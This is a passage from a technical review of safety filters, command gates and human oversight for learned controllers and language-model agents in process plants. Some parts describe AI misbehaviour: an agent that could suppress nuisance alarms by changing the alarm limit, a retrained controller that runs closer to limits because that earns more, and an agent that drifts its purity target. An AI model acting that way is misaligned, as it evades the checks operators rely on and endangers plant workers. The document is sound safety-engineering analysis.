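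Control barrier functions avoid the hard switch. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the plant's state x that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter then allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −a h(x)

where a is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. If the learned controller always pushes as hard as the condition allows, h shrinks by the same fraction every minute and never reaches zero.

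Usually many commands meet the condition. The filter picks the one nearest to what the learned controller asked for by solving a small optimisation problem at every time step:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² over the available commands u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −a h(x)

Here u_L is the learned controller's command. If u_L already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. When the system's rate of change depends linearly on the command, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. In the vehicle example, a switching filter brakes at full force 3.6 metres from the obstacle. The survey's barrier filter, with a = 2 per second, begins to brake gently at 6.6 metres.

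Finding h is the hard part. Hess and colleagues report that no general method exists, particularly when the actuators have limits, and that hand-designed functions tend to give safe sets much smaller than the largest possible. Most automatic methods need a polynomial model of the plant. The standard condition also ignores disturbances, so a robust version requires it to hold under the worst disturbance in the stated range.

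A predictive filter instead plans ahead at each step from the plant's current state. It searches for a sequence of commands that begins with the learned controller's command, respects every limit and ends in a small set of states that engineers have already shown to be safe. If such a sequence exists, the filter passes the controller's command to the plant. Otherwise, it finds the sequence that meets the other two conditions and whose first command is closest to the controller's, and sends only that first command.

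The engineers need a proof only for the small final set, which may be as simple as "standing still", and the search extends that set. In the vehicle example, looking 1.5 seconds ahead is enough to closely reproduce the least restrictive filter's behaviour at speeds up to 7.5 metres per second. But the filter needs an accurate model and a solver that always finishes in time, and Hess and colleagues consider both unsolved problems for nonlinear systems.

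*A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) applies a predictive filter to the continuous biopharmaceutical production of antibodies, where the controller has to keep the sugar chains attached to the product within specification. Because the model is uncertain, the filter requires each limit to hold with a margin. The method tunes this margin, because too small a margin allows violations and too large a one wastes production. The paper assumes, but doesn't prove, that the process stays stable when the filter alters commands, so the filter is not fully verified.

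### A filter for a tank level

A level filter needs only a few lines of arithmetic. Take an open storage tank with a floor area of 2 m² and a maximum level of 4 m, and let L be the level. The barrier function is the remaining height, h = 4 − L. A net inflow of q cubic metres a minute raises the level by q/2 metres a minute, so h falls at that rate. With a set at 0.1 per minute, the condition becomes

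−q/2 ≥ −0.1 × (4 − L), or q ≤ 0.2 × (4 − L)

The net inflow may not exceed 0.4 m³ a minute at a level of 2 m, or 0.04 m³ a minute at 3.8 m. At 4 m it must be zero or less.

Suppose the tank level is 3.8 m, the inflow is 0.50 m³ a minute, and the learned controller sets the outflow to 0.40. The net inflow would be 0.10, more than the filter permits, so the filter sends the nearest permitted outflow, 0.46. If the controller keeps setting the outflow too low, the remaining height shrinks from 20 cm to about 12 cm after five minutes and 7 cm after ten, but the tank doesn't overflow. A high-level trip would not have acted until the level reached its limit, and would then have shut off the inflow.

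This works only if the outlet can carry away the largest inflow the tank might receive. Otherwise, the 4-metre line is not the edge of a safe set. If the outlet could pass no more than 0.45 m³ a minute, for example, no available command would meet the condition and the optimisation would have no solution.

Suppose the level sensor reads 0.3 m low. When the level in the tank is 3.8 m, the sensor reads 3.5 m and the filter permits a net inflow of 0.10 m³ a minute. If the learned controller uses the full allowance from then on, the liquid reaches the rim in about five minutes. The sensor then reads 3.7 m, so the filter still permits 0.06 m³ a minute and the tank overflows. The proof and the code are both correct, but the filter relies on a reading that is 0.3 m too low.

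Engineers can allow for a sensor error if they know its maximum size. Here they could set the filter's limit at 3.7 m and leave the top 0.3 m of the tank unused. The error from a sensor stuck at one value has no such maximum. The plant then depends on the trip, which helps only if the trip has its own sensor.

### What a filter does to the risk

Hess and colleagues connect filters to the risk calculations in safety standards. They write the risk of a hazard as a product of four factors, which must stay below whatever level the authorities accept:

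risk = R_HB × P_E|HB × P_C|E × P_S|C

R_HB is how often the system behaves hazardously. P_E|HB is the probability that this behaviour leads to a critical event, P_C|E is the probability that nobody and nothing can control the event, and P_S|C is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm.

A filter lowers the third factor, the probability that a critical episode cannot be controlled. It doesn't make the learned controller send fewer bad commands or make an explosion less severe. Suppose a controller behaves hazardously ten times a year, a fifth of these episodes become critical, a tenth of the critical ones cannot be controlled, and half of those cause severe harm. The risk is then 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.1 episodes of severe harm a year. A filter that reduced the third factor to 0.001 would cut the risk to 0.001 a year.

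In theory, a filter can reduce this factor to zero, because inside a safe set some command always keeps the system out of harm. Hess and colleagues call this an idealisation. It requires accurate measurement of the state and complete knowledge of the possible disturbances, states and commands, and their own derivation assumes perfect measurement. Real disturbances may be unknown or change over time, and real sensors are noisy, so they conclude that in practice a filter can only reduce the factor. They do not say by how much, so an analyst cannot yet assign a value to this third factor.

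They also qualify the claim that a filter saves effort. Proving that a safe set exists and that the filter can hold the plant inside it may take as much work as validating the control function itself. The filter would then lose much of its advantage for a controller that never changes. The argument remains strong for a controller that engineers retrain every month, because the proof about the filter stays valid as long as the plant does not change.

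A filter's reliability also depends on how engineers build it. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines barrier filters that use a learned model of the system, with a safety margin to cover the model's errors. Engineers may calibrate the margin on data collected under one controller and keep it after retraining, but the new controller visits different states, where the model's errors are different. In the paper, a fixed margin covered between 0.3 and 95 per cent of errors, depending on the controller.

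A filter also enforces only the limits written into it. In simulated quadrotor flights in the same paper, the filter prevented every violation of the limits it enforced, but the aircraft broke other limits on 12.6 per cent of time steps. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, found a similar gap in a monitor for a simulated car's pedestrian detector. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures that the detector had not signalled. In the other two, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, and the monitor had no rule for that. A filter would miss the worn valve seal in the previous section for the same reason, unless its designers had included a limit on valve movement.

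### What filtering costs in production

The case for filters is partly economic. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't lower the best long-run performance a learned controller can reach. However, the filters that engineers can compute for a large plant are often far from permissive, so the result may not apply to them.

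Robot experiments support correcting commands early. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a simulated robot arm working next to a person, with a failsafe manoeuvre for when its learned controller chose an unsafe movement. Replacing or adjusting commands before they required the failsafe cut these interventions by a factor of ten, to about 0.25 per cent. Replacing commands did not reduce performance, while adjusting them reduced it slightly.

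Hitachi commissioned a related design for factories from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. The institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated robot arm that had to carry a workpiece to a target while a worker entered its space in different ways. The arm's movement planner was trained by reinforcement learning and came with no guarantee. The engineers listed the ways the planner could go wrong and wrapped it in an "AI Safety Envelope", a set of protective, monitoring and checking measures that act while the robot runs.

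Fraunhofer IKS tested the envelope in 10,000 simulated scenarios and counted how often the arm finished safely and how often it completed the task. Each of the envelope's safety measures improved safety, and combining them improved it further. However, the envelope intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely on its own. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but publishes neither rate, so a factory owner can't check that judgement. The envelope's measures each reduce risk, but there is no proof that the arm stays in a safe set.

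There is less evidence from real equipment. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) reports that a learned policy driving a real loader strayed from three test paths by up to 0.87, 1.54 and 1.91 metres. The paper adds three forms of predictive filter because the policy alone cannot guarantee that the machine stays within its limits. However, a loader has far fewer variables than a refinery unit and can usually just stop.

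Process engineering is further behind. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) names barrier functions and invariant sets as possible ways to provide the guarantees that plants need. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to avoid the need for a plant model by training the filter with penalties for breaking a limit and for departing from the controller's command. The filter is then another learned component, so the safety argument depends entirely on verifying it after training.

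### Commands from language-model agents

The filters described so far correct numbers, such as a valve opening or a flow. A language-model agent may instead issue a command to start a standby pump or switch on a heater. Such a command has no "nearest permitted" version, so the filter has to accept or reject it as a whole.

Whether a command is safe often depends on the state of the machine. An operator can safely request a machine speed of 100 revolutions a minute when the light curtain, a protective beam sensor, is clear, but the same request is dangerous when somebody has stepped through the beam. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) built 15 pairs of cases like this from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Both cases in a pair had the same command, but the correct answer was "allow" in one machine state and "deny" in the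 other. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

Given only the command, or the command and the safety rules, none of the four models could reliably distinguish the two cases in a pair, because the input text was identical for both. Two models each got one pair right through random variation between answers. One model denied every command and was still right in 33 of 50 cases, because most were unsafe. Its accuracy alone would not have shown that it wasn't distinguishing safe cases from unsafe ones.

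When the researchers added the machine state, Mistral Small 24B got 13 of the 15 pairs right, Qwen 2.5 14B got 11 and Mistral 7B got 4. Llama 3.1 8B got none and continued to deny nearly everything. A conventional program that applied the rules to the state got all 15, but the same rules had defined the correct answers, so this confirms only that the information was sufficient to determine them.

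The scores deserve little weight. The models have between 7 and 24 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules, supplied clean and current state values, and ran nothing on a machine or simulator. The result about missing information is much stronger, because no system, however capable, can reliably answer both halves of a pair correctly when their inputs are identical.

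This rules out general-purpose content filters as the last check. Taukoor and colleagues tested two that read only the text. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 commands labelled harmless. The researchers recommend translating the request into a proposed action, reading the machine state from a trusted source, checking every applicable rule, and only then allowing or denying the change. The state must not change between the check and the action in a way that makes the decision wrong, and the controller must keep its own interlocks.

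ADMITBench, a framework from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, applies a broader set of checks. Misra and colleagues start from the observation that an agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still propose a harmful action. The agent therefore has to submit a structured record of its proposal, including the evidence it used, the checks it made and the way to reverse the action. The record must pass five gates:

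| Gate | What the record must show |
|---|---|
| T0 | It is complete and consistent with the plant's description |
| T1 | Its evidence exists, is current and comes from a valid source |
| T2 | It identifies the relevant hazard well enough to justify the action |
| T3 | The agent has the authority to act and has followed the procedure |
| T4 | The predicted physical consequences are acceptable |

An action that fails any gate receives no score, however well it does at the others, so a useful but unauthorised action never appears in the ranking. The framework also accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper answers. In one distillation case, where the agent lacks the authority to act, "escalate" is the only response that passes.

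The gates always give the same verdict for the same record, but people wrote the rules, and a wrong rule produces the same wrong verdict each time. The August 2026 release covers only two plants, a stirred reactor and a distillation column, both described by the same project team, and includes no results for any model. ADMITBench is an offline test, although in a later experiment its gates ran as a live check.

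### Two experiments on simulated plants

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) ran that experiment in *OperAItor*. They simulated a plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant had eight ordinary control loops and 11 independent safety functions. A language-model agent could change the loops' targets, start standby pumps and request a few auxiliary operations, but it could not bypass the safety functions. They ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a failed pump or a loss of cooling. With no agent, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop.

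The table compares five ways of treating the agent's commands by the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. All five first rejected malformed or out-of-range commands. The first made no further check. The second asked the same language model to judge the proposal, and the third simulated the proposal's effects for 30 minutes on a copy of the plant. The last two applied ADMITBench's rule gates, T0 to T3, one with the T4 simulation and one without.

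| Model | No check | Second model call | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, on new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Most of the improvement over 18 stops came from having an agent at all. The checks made little difference for three of the models when they decided only on new events. They helped most where the agent was weak or acted often. Asking the model to judge its own proposal made results worse in two of the five rows, which is a reason to prefer a check that works differently from the agent.

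A check can prevent a shutdown, as it did in one scenario where liquid was leaking from a drum at the top of the column. The unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, so the control loop drew off even more liquid, and the plant stopped 23 minutes into the run. Without an agent, the plant would have run for 46 minutes. The simulation check reduced production instead of lowering the target level, which kept the plant running until the leak ended.

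In four other scenarios, the condenser lost its cooling, and no single action the researchers evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. A filter cannot help in these cases because it has no safe command to substitute. The remaining options are a combination of actions, a controlled shutdown or a different plant design.

Checking took time, but the simulation paused the plant while the agent decided, so the delay did not affect the simulated plant. Mistral 7B with the simulation check took 405 seconds per decision on average, and in the fastest scenario the plant would have stopped about 414 seconds after the fault. Vyas and Mercangöz also ran each combination only once and gave the simulation check an exact copy of the plant, which no real operator has. The checked agents other than Llama recovered between $209,000 and $265,000 of a $399,000 loss when they decided on new events, but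 most of that loss was an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop.

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested one gate in more detail. Every five minutes, a language model proposed purity targets for the two products of a simulated distillation column. The gate copied the state of the column, simulated the next 30 minutes and checked nine limits. If the simulation violated any of them, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last target it had accepted.

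The gate limited the effect of one serious failure. Under some conditions, the agent treated the column's drifting purity as its new target instead of returning to specification. At the worst operating point, the median control error over an hour was 6.40 without the gate and 0.49 with it, compared with about 0.38 for a conventional predictive controller over a wider range of conditions. But the gate didn't detect the start of the drift, because each early proposal was harmless over the next 30 minutes and only the sequence was dangerous. When the agent later tried to return to specification, the gate blocked the attempt because the sudden change would have broken another limit. A one-line change to the agent's instructions fixed the underlying problem.

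In 200 gated runs, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, or 32 per cent. By Rosenthal's count, 318 of the blocks changed what the plant did. Another 221 replaced a target with an identical one, and 51 ended the run because the gate had no earlier accepted target to fall back on. Nearly all the blocks occurred because the gate's upper limit on the purity of the top product was the same as the required purity, 99 per cent, so a column running almost perfectly could exceed the limit by a few hundredths of a percentage point. At one operating point, this ended all 50 runs at the first decision.

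This shows that a target needs some distance from a limit, and it weakens the claim that filters cause fewer stops than trips. Filters cause fewer stops only if somebody designs the target, the limit and the fallback action together. Rosenthal also reports that the gate caught 100 per cent of unsafe proposals, but explains that this was guaranteed because the gate's own simulation defined which proposals were unsafe.

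### Where agent-run designs put the check

Both experiments put the check between the agent and the ordinary control loops, so the agent never moves a valve directly. Some recent designs give agents the larger job of writing the control program itself but keep language models out of moment-to-moment control. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns a written task into a control application and installs it. Deterministic code, which always responds to the same inputs in the same way, then operates the actuators. The October demonstration used coloured lights in place of a conveyor, a sensor and a robot arm.

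A month later, Liu, Zhou and colleagues built a real sorting workstation along these lines (*AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, 2026). Agents wrote the program that coordinates the conveyor and robot, and later added a camera for inspection. When such a program uses AI outputs while it runs, its supervisory logic specifies the conditions for accepting them, how long to wait, and what to do if they are late, invalid or missing. For example, if every storage place is full, the conveyor stays stopped until an operator intervenes.

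This resembles Simplex, except that the agents also write and test the supervisory logic. In Simplex, engineers verify the switching rule and the fallback independently of the untrusted controller. Deterministic code repeats any mistake in it on every cycle, and commissioning the workstation exposed weaknesses in how the agents diagnosed problems and verified physical behaviour. To follow the filter argument, a plant would need a separate check that the agents cannot write or change, with limits that engineers derive from the equipment.

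## The case for keeping operators in charge, and how well people can do it

Trips and filters protect only against hazards that somebody has written into them, but people can sometimes notice others. When the policy in the earlier example wore out the tank's valve seal by constantly moving the valve, pressure and level stayed within limits, but an operator on a routine round might have heard the valve or smelled the gas. An operator who checked a sight glass on the storage tank could have discovered that the level sensor read 0.3 m low. Operators also know things that no instrument measures, such as that contractors are welding near the flare line that morning.

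This is the main argument for giving trained people the final say over a learned controller. Operators can also prevent needless stops by recognising false alarms, as Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) point out in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, a consultants' paper on independent protection layers. But having the final say can mean several different jobs, and people do some of them badly.

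### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the operator sees | What the operator may do | What the operator must do in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The usual displays, plus a recommendation | Follow, change or ignore the recommendation | Run the plant as before; the advice sets no deadline of its own |
| Approval of each move | A proposed command, ideally with its reasons and predicted effect | Accept or reject it | Decide before the plant has changed so much that the proposal is out of date |
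| Automatic control with override | A plant that the learned controller is already running | Take over at any moment | Notice a problem without being prompted, and take over before it is too late |
| Intervention only on alarm | Little that needs attention until an alarm sounds | Carry out the written response or stop the plant | Detect, diagnose and act, with time left for the plant to respond |

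*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated control room where a suggestion box shows the root cause of a predicted failure before any alarm sounds, along with a short version of the procedure. Participants who agree with the suggestion acknowledge it and then carry out the steps themselves. The learned software never operates the valves directly, but an operator who follows every suggestion has effectively handed control to it.

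Requiring operator approval suits controllers that act infrequently. A policy that outputs a valve position every second would need 3,600 approvals an hour, far more than an operator could give. An agent that proposes a new pressure target every five minutes would need 144 in a 12-hour shift. An operator could review that many, but may stop reading them if nearly all are sensible. Designers also have to decide what happens when nobody responds to a proposal. Keeping the last approved target is a reasonable default when the plant is steady, but a poor one when the pressure is already rising.

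An override gives the operator more power but less help in using it. On the separator tank, the learned controller moves the gas valve all day, and the operator may switch to the conventional loop at any time but gets no prompt when this becomes necessary. The switch also has to work when the learned software has frozen or is sending bad commands, so its signal must reach the valve without passing through that software.

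Under the alarm-only arrangement, one person can supervise several units, which is much of its commercial appeal. But someone has to decide in advance which conditions trigger an alarm, so the operator no longer looks for unforeseen problems. The plant then loses part of the benefit that justified keeping a person in charge.

### What the authorities ask for

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises owners of critical infrastructure on machine-learning software in the computers and networks that control physical equipment. It tells them to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. That delay limits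 what an override alone can do. Where AI is changing the control logic, the guidance therefore says owners should add points at which a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state.

The guidance is firmest about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also recommends fail-safe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control at set performance thresholds. Owners should add the new failure states to their safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. They should also negotiate vendor contracts that let the operator switch AI features off.

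CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It proposes training that includes checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the operator's own senses. The guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't specify how many hours of manual operation are enough or how quickly an operator must be able to take over.

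Article 14 of the EU AI Act is law, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and not every plant controller is one. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to this must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output. The Act also calls for them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations.

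Article 14 also requires a stop button, or a similar procedure, that brings the AI system to a halt in a safe state. On a process plant, a useful stop button has to start the fallback controller or the shutdown as well. If an operator only halts the tank's learned controller while the gas valve is shut, the pressure keeps rising.

Under Article 14, the oversight measures depend on the system's risk, autonomy and context of use, but the Article sets no response time or success rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that oversight deals with the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, accuracy and robustness, have been applied. A plant can therefore comply with Article 14 and still have no basis for counting its operators as a safeguard in a layer of protection analysis.

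### When an alarm response counts as a layer

Process safety engineers already have rules for counting an operator's response as a layer of protection. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates major hazard sites in Britain, and its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in 2020, defines the layer as a complete chain of sensor, alarm, operator response and the equipment through which the operator acts. A chain with a risk reduction factor of up to 10 is a low-integrity function. An owner who claims more than 10 has to treat the whole chain, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511.

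An alarm can count for a factor of 10 against a learned controller's errors only if it is independent of that controller. On the tank, this means a transmitter that the controller does not use and an alarm limit that it cannot change. Otherwise, an agent instructed to stop nuisance alarms could do so by changing the limit. The operator also needs a way to act that does not depend on the failed equipment, because an instruction to open the gas valve is useless if the controller has shut it and it has stuck.

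The operator's response can just as easily lose its independence from the other layers. If the operator presses a button that closes the inlet shutdown valve, and the automatic high-pressure shutdown uses that same valve, both layers fail when the valve seizes. A separate valve to the flare would solve this, but the plant would have to buy and test it.

The response must also be written down. HSE's *Control systems* repeats industry guidance that the procedure for a safety-related alarm should be simple, obvious and always the same. The alarm should stay visible while it is active. Bridges and colleagues recommend a troubleshooting guide that opens with one click from the control display. The guide lists the immediate action, how to decide whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause.

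Every operator who might be on duty needs training in the response, including those who cover for holidays and illness. The plant must then show that the training worked. Bridges and colleagues accept a failure probability of 0.1 on expert judgement alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, clear instructions and feedback that the action is working, and needs no one else's help. Otherwise they require a calculation or drills.

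*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies gave operators' responses to alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others allowed a risk reduction factor of 100. HSE's older guidance gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to act correctly, and 0.01 as the best achievable with exceptional care. Bridges and colleagues limit the claim to 0.1, which is a risk reduction factor of 10. They cite 1983 estimates for nuclear control rooms, in which operators have a 90 per cent chance of a correct diagnosis after 10 minutes and need 40 minutes to reach 99 per cent. On those figures, a factor of 100 would require a very slow plant, so 10 is the sensible maximum for most plants.

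Bridges and colleagues give no credit for an operator response that requires diagnosing a novel fault. The best reason to have people in the control room is that they can notice problems nobody foresaw, but no analyst can count on this, because nobody can write a procedure or run a drill for such problems beforehand.

### A time budget

The last condition is that everything the operator and the plant have to do must fit within the process safety time. If a learned controller wrongly closes the gas valve on a slow plant, for example, that time might be 10 minutes.

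| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detection: the alarm sounds and the operator notices it | 1 |
| Diagnosis: the operator works out what is wrong and what to do | 5 |
| Action: the operator opens a separate valve to the flare | 2 |
| Plant response: the pressure stops rising and begins to fall | 3 |
| Total needed | 11 |
| Available | 10 |

The response takes a minute too long, so it gets no credit in the analysis (a risk reduction factor of 1). The operator may well succeed under favorable conditions, and the plant should still have the alarm.

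Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes for diagnosis when the alarm is clear, the unit is simple and its operators have a troubleshooting guide. They allow 10 minutes for a complex unit, which would raise the total to 16. Operators usually decide faster, in under a minute for the kind of alarm that qualifies, but the method uses fixed times because assessors' estimates varied so much.

Engineers can try to shorten the other steps. An alarm set closer to normal operation might shorten detection by half a minute, which is not enough here. If the operator currently has to walk to the flare valve, a remotely operated valve might cut the action from two minutes to half a minute. The total would then be 9.5 minutes, 30 seconds less than the time available.

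Most engineers would want a larger margin than that. Bridges and colleagues usually want the allowed response time to be no more than half the process safety time, but more than 5 minutes for a problem the operator can handle from the control room and more than 10 minutes for one that requires work in the plant. These rules exclude any alarm response where the process safety time is 10 minutes or less, and any field response where it is 20 minutes or less. A high-pressure trip needs no diagnosis and can act within seconds.

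A learned controller can also shorten the time that the operator's credit depends on. Suppose that the pressure rises by 1 bar a minute after the valve closes and that harm occurs 20 bar above the normal pressure. The process safety time is then 20 minutes, and an 11-minute response leaves a margin of nine minutes. After retraining, the controller runs the process 8 bar closer to the limit because that earns more. The process safety time falls to 12 minutes and the margin to one, even though the alarm, the procedure and the operator's training are unchanged. The team that reviews a retrained controller therefore needs to recalculate the time budget, or clamp the controller's targets so that the old calculation stays valid.

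### The ironies of automation

This division of labour caused problems in plants long before learned controllers. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, often with little support. She wrote that the operator's job is reduced to monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, calling someone more experienced or taking over.

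Both tasks are difficult. Operators who rarely control the plant by hand get worse at it, yet they take over only when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They also lose track of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators running a plant by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Under the time budget above, an operator who has been watching three other units has five minutes to do this.

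Operators' limited attention affects how well they can monitor a controller. Bainbridge cited wartime and post-war research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. A good controller also hides developing faults. If the tank's gas valve is slowly clogging, the controller opens it further and the pressure trend stays flat. The operator sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open, and then the pressure climbs quickly.

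Owners install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. Learned controllers make this harder. An operator can judge an ordinary pressure loop because everybody knows that high pressure should open the valve. A learned policy that controls pressure and level together may close the valve instead, and the operator may be unable to tell whether this is a mistake or a good response that no operator would think of.

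Bainbridge's paper is a review and an argument, with no new experiment. It concerns the automation of more than 40 years ago, but CISA repeated its main claims in 2025, and the accident record gives them some support.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped liquid in for about three hours while almost none flowed out. The level transmitter could measure only the bottom few metres of the tower, and its reading became misleading once the liquid rose above that range. Shortly before the accident, it showed a level of about 3 metres and falling, but the liquid was nearly 50 metres deep. A separate high-level alarm did not sound.

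The liquid then overflowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to collect releases, which vented to the air through a stack. According to CSB (2025), a digest from the US Chemical Safety Board, the drum rapidly overfilled and liquid shot out of the stack. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured about 180.

The tower had no learned controller. Its operators could stop the feed at any time, but that didn't help because their instruments showed the level falling. This is the same problem as the stuck transmitter in the first section, except that people rather than a control loop relied on the false reading. A trip that used the same transmitter would also have failed, but one with its own working sensor would have stopped the feed whatever the operators believed.

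Management had also made the operators' job harder. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports that budget cuts had left the refinery with fewer operators and less money for training. BP's own investigators assumed that the high- and low-level alarms had not worked. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* reports that the company still announced disciplinary action against supervisors and hourly workers and dismissed several employees. A company that gives its operators final authority over a learned controller could similarly blame them for errors they had no way to see.

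### How often operators get it right

In drills, trained operators appear to perform much better than Texas City would suggest. Bridges and colleagues report drills at three sites, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing a critical alarm, such as a high oil temperature in a compressor or a high level in a condenser, and timed the response. The operator passed by completing the right action before the deadline on the card.

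Operators passed all 98 drills. Average times for the 12 alarms ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against deadlines of 10 to 30 minutes. If the drills were a fair sample, the failure rate would probably be under about 3 per cent, well below the 10 per cent that a risk reduction factor of 10 allows.

However, the card spared operators the hardest part of the task, which is noticing an alarm among others. Each drill also involved a single known problem with a practised answer. The results therefore support the credit for a well-rehearsed response once the operator has noticed the alarm, but not for supervising a learned controller in general.

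Bridges and colleagues also offer a way to calculate the failure probability, which shows how quickly the credit can disappear. The calculation starts from an error probability of 0.0008, the lowest they consider possible, and multiplies it by a practice factor. Here n is the number of times a year that each operator performs the response, in drills or in earnest:

practice factor = (250 / n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n / 1000)²

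An operator who practises once a year has a factor of about 27, which gives a failure probability of about 0.022. This probability is then multiplied to account for working conditions. Slight fatigue doubles it, and extreme fatigue multiplies it by 20. A written procedure that is no more than three-quarters accurate also multiplies it by 20, to about 0.44, and Bridges and colleagues call that level of accuracy normal for the process industry. A probability above 0.1 earns no credit, so under this method many existing plants would have to correct their procedures before claiming any. The multipliers come partly from nuclear power and partly from the consultants' own data, and are better for ranking problems than for predicting a failure rate.

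### Experiments with AI support

A learned system can also help the operator instead of running the plant. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested this with 92 volunteers on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The volunteers were mostly chemical engineering students, and their average age was 25. The researchers split them into four groups of 23, each with one more form of support than the last, and analysed data from 87 people.

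| Group | Support |
|---|---|
| 1 | Paper procedures and unfiltered alarms |
| 2 | As group 1, with alarms prioritised |
| 3 | As group 2, with procedures on screen |
| 4 | As group 3, with an AI adviser that detected the fault early and listed its consequences and the steps to recover |

Each participant faced three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. The hardest was a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while an imaginary colleague repaired the equipment in the field.

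In the two easier faults, participants with the AI adviser reacted and recovered faster than group 3 and saw fewer alarms. In the nitrogen supply failure, they also set the pump more accurately. The share of participants who failed did not change significantly in either case, so the benefit was mainly speed. In the alarm flood, the adviser had no significant effect on errors, accuracy or reaction time. The only significant difference was that participants acknowledged more alarms.

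Another comparison on the same simulator, with 48 volunteers, measured reaction times and workload. With AI support, the average reaction time fell from 276 to 107 seconds in the pressure control failure and from 267 to 63 in the nitrogen supply failure. In the cooling failure it fell from 190 to 117 seconds, but participants varied so much that the difference could have been chance. Overall workload, measured by a standard questionnaire on mental demand, time pressure and effort, was about the same with and without the support, though people who had it were less frustrated.

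These results are consistent with the concern raised by the time budget. Support saved minutes on simple faults, for which a written procedure would also have worked, but made little measurable difference when many alarms arrived together. Similarly, research on displays that predict when critical alarms will occur found that operators reached a diagnosis sooner but were no more likely to be right.

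Students' results on a simulator are a poor guide to how experienced operators would perform, who might handle an alarm flood better or trust the adviser less. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. It was not designed to test how people behave when the advice is wrong, which matters most for safety. Outside process plants, Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports research that linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions by its users. The researchers concluded that good AI performance and brief training are not enough, and that organisations should test people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor advice. Plant owners could do this on the training simulators that many already have.

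### What improves the odds

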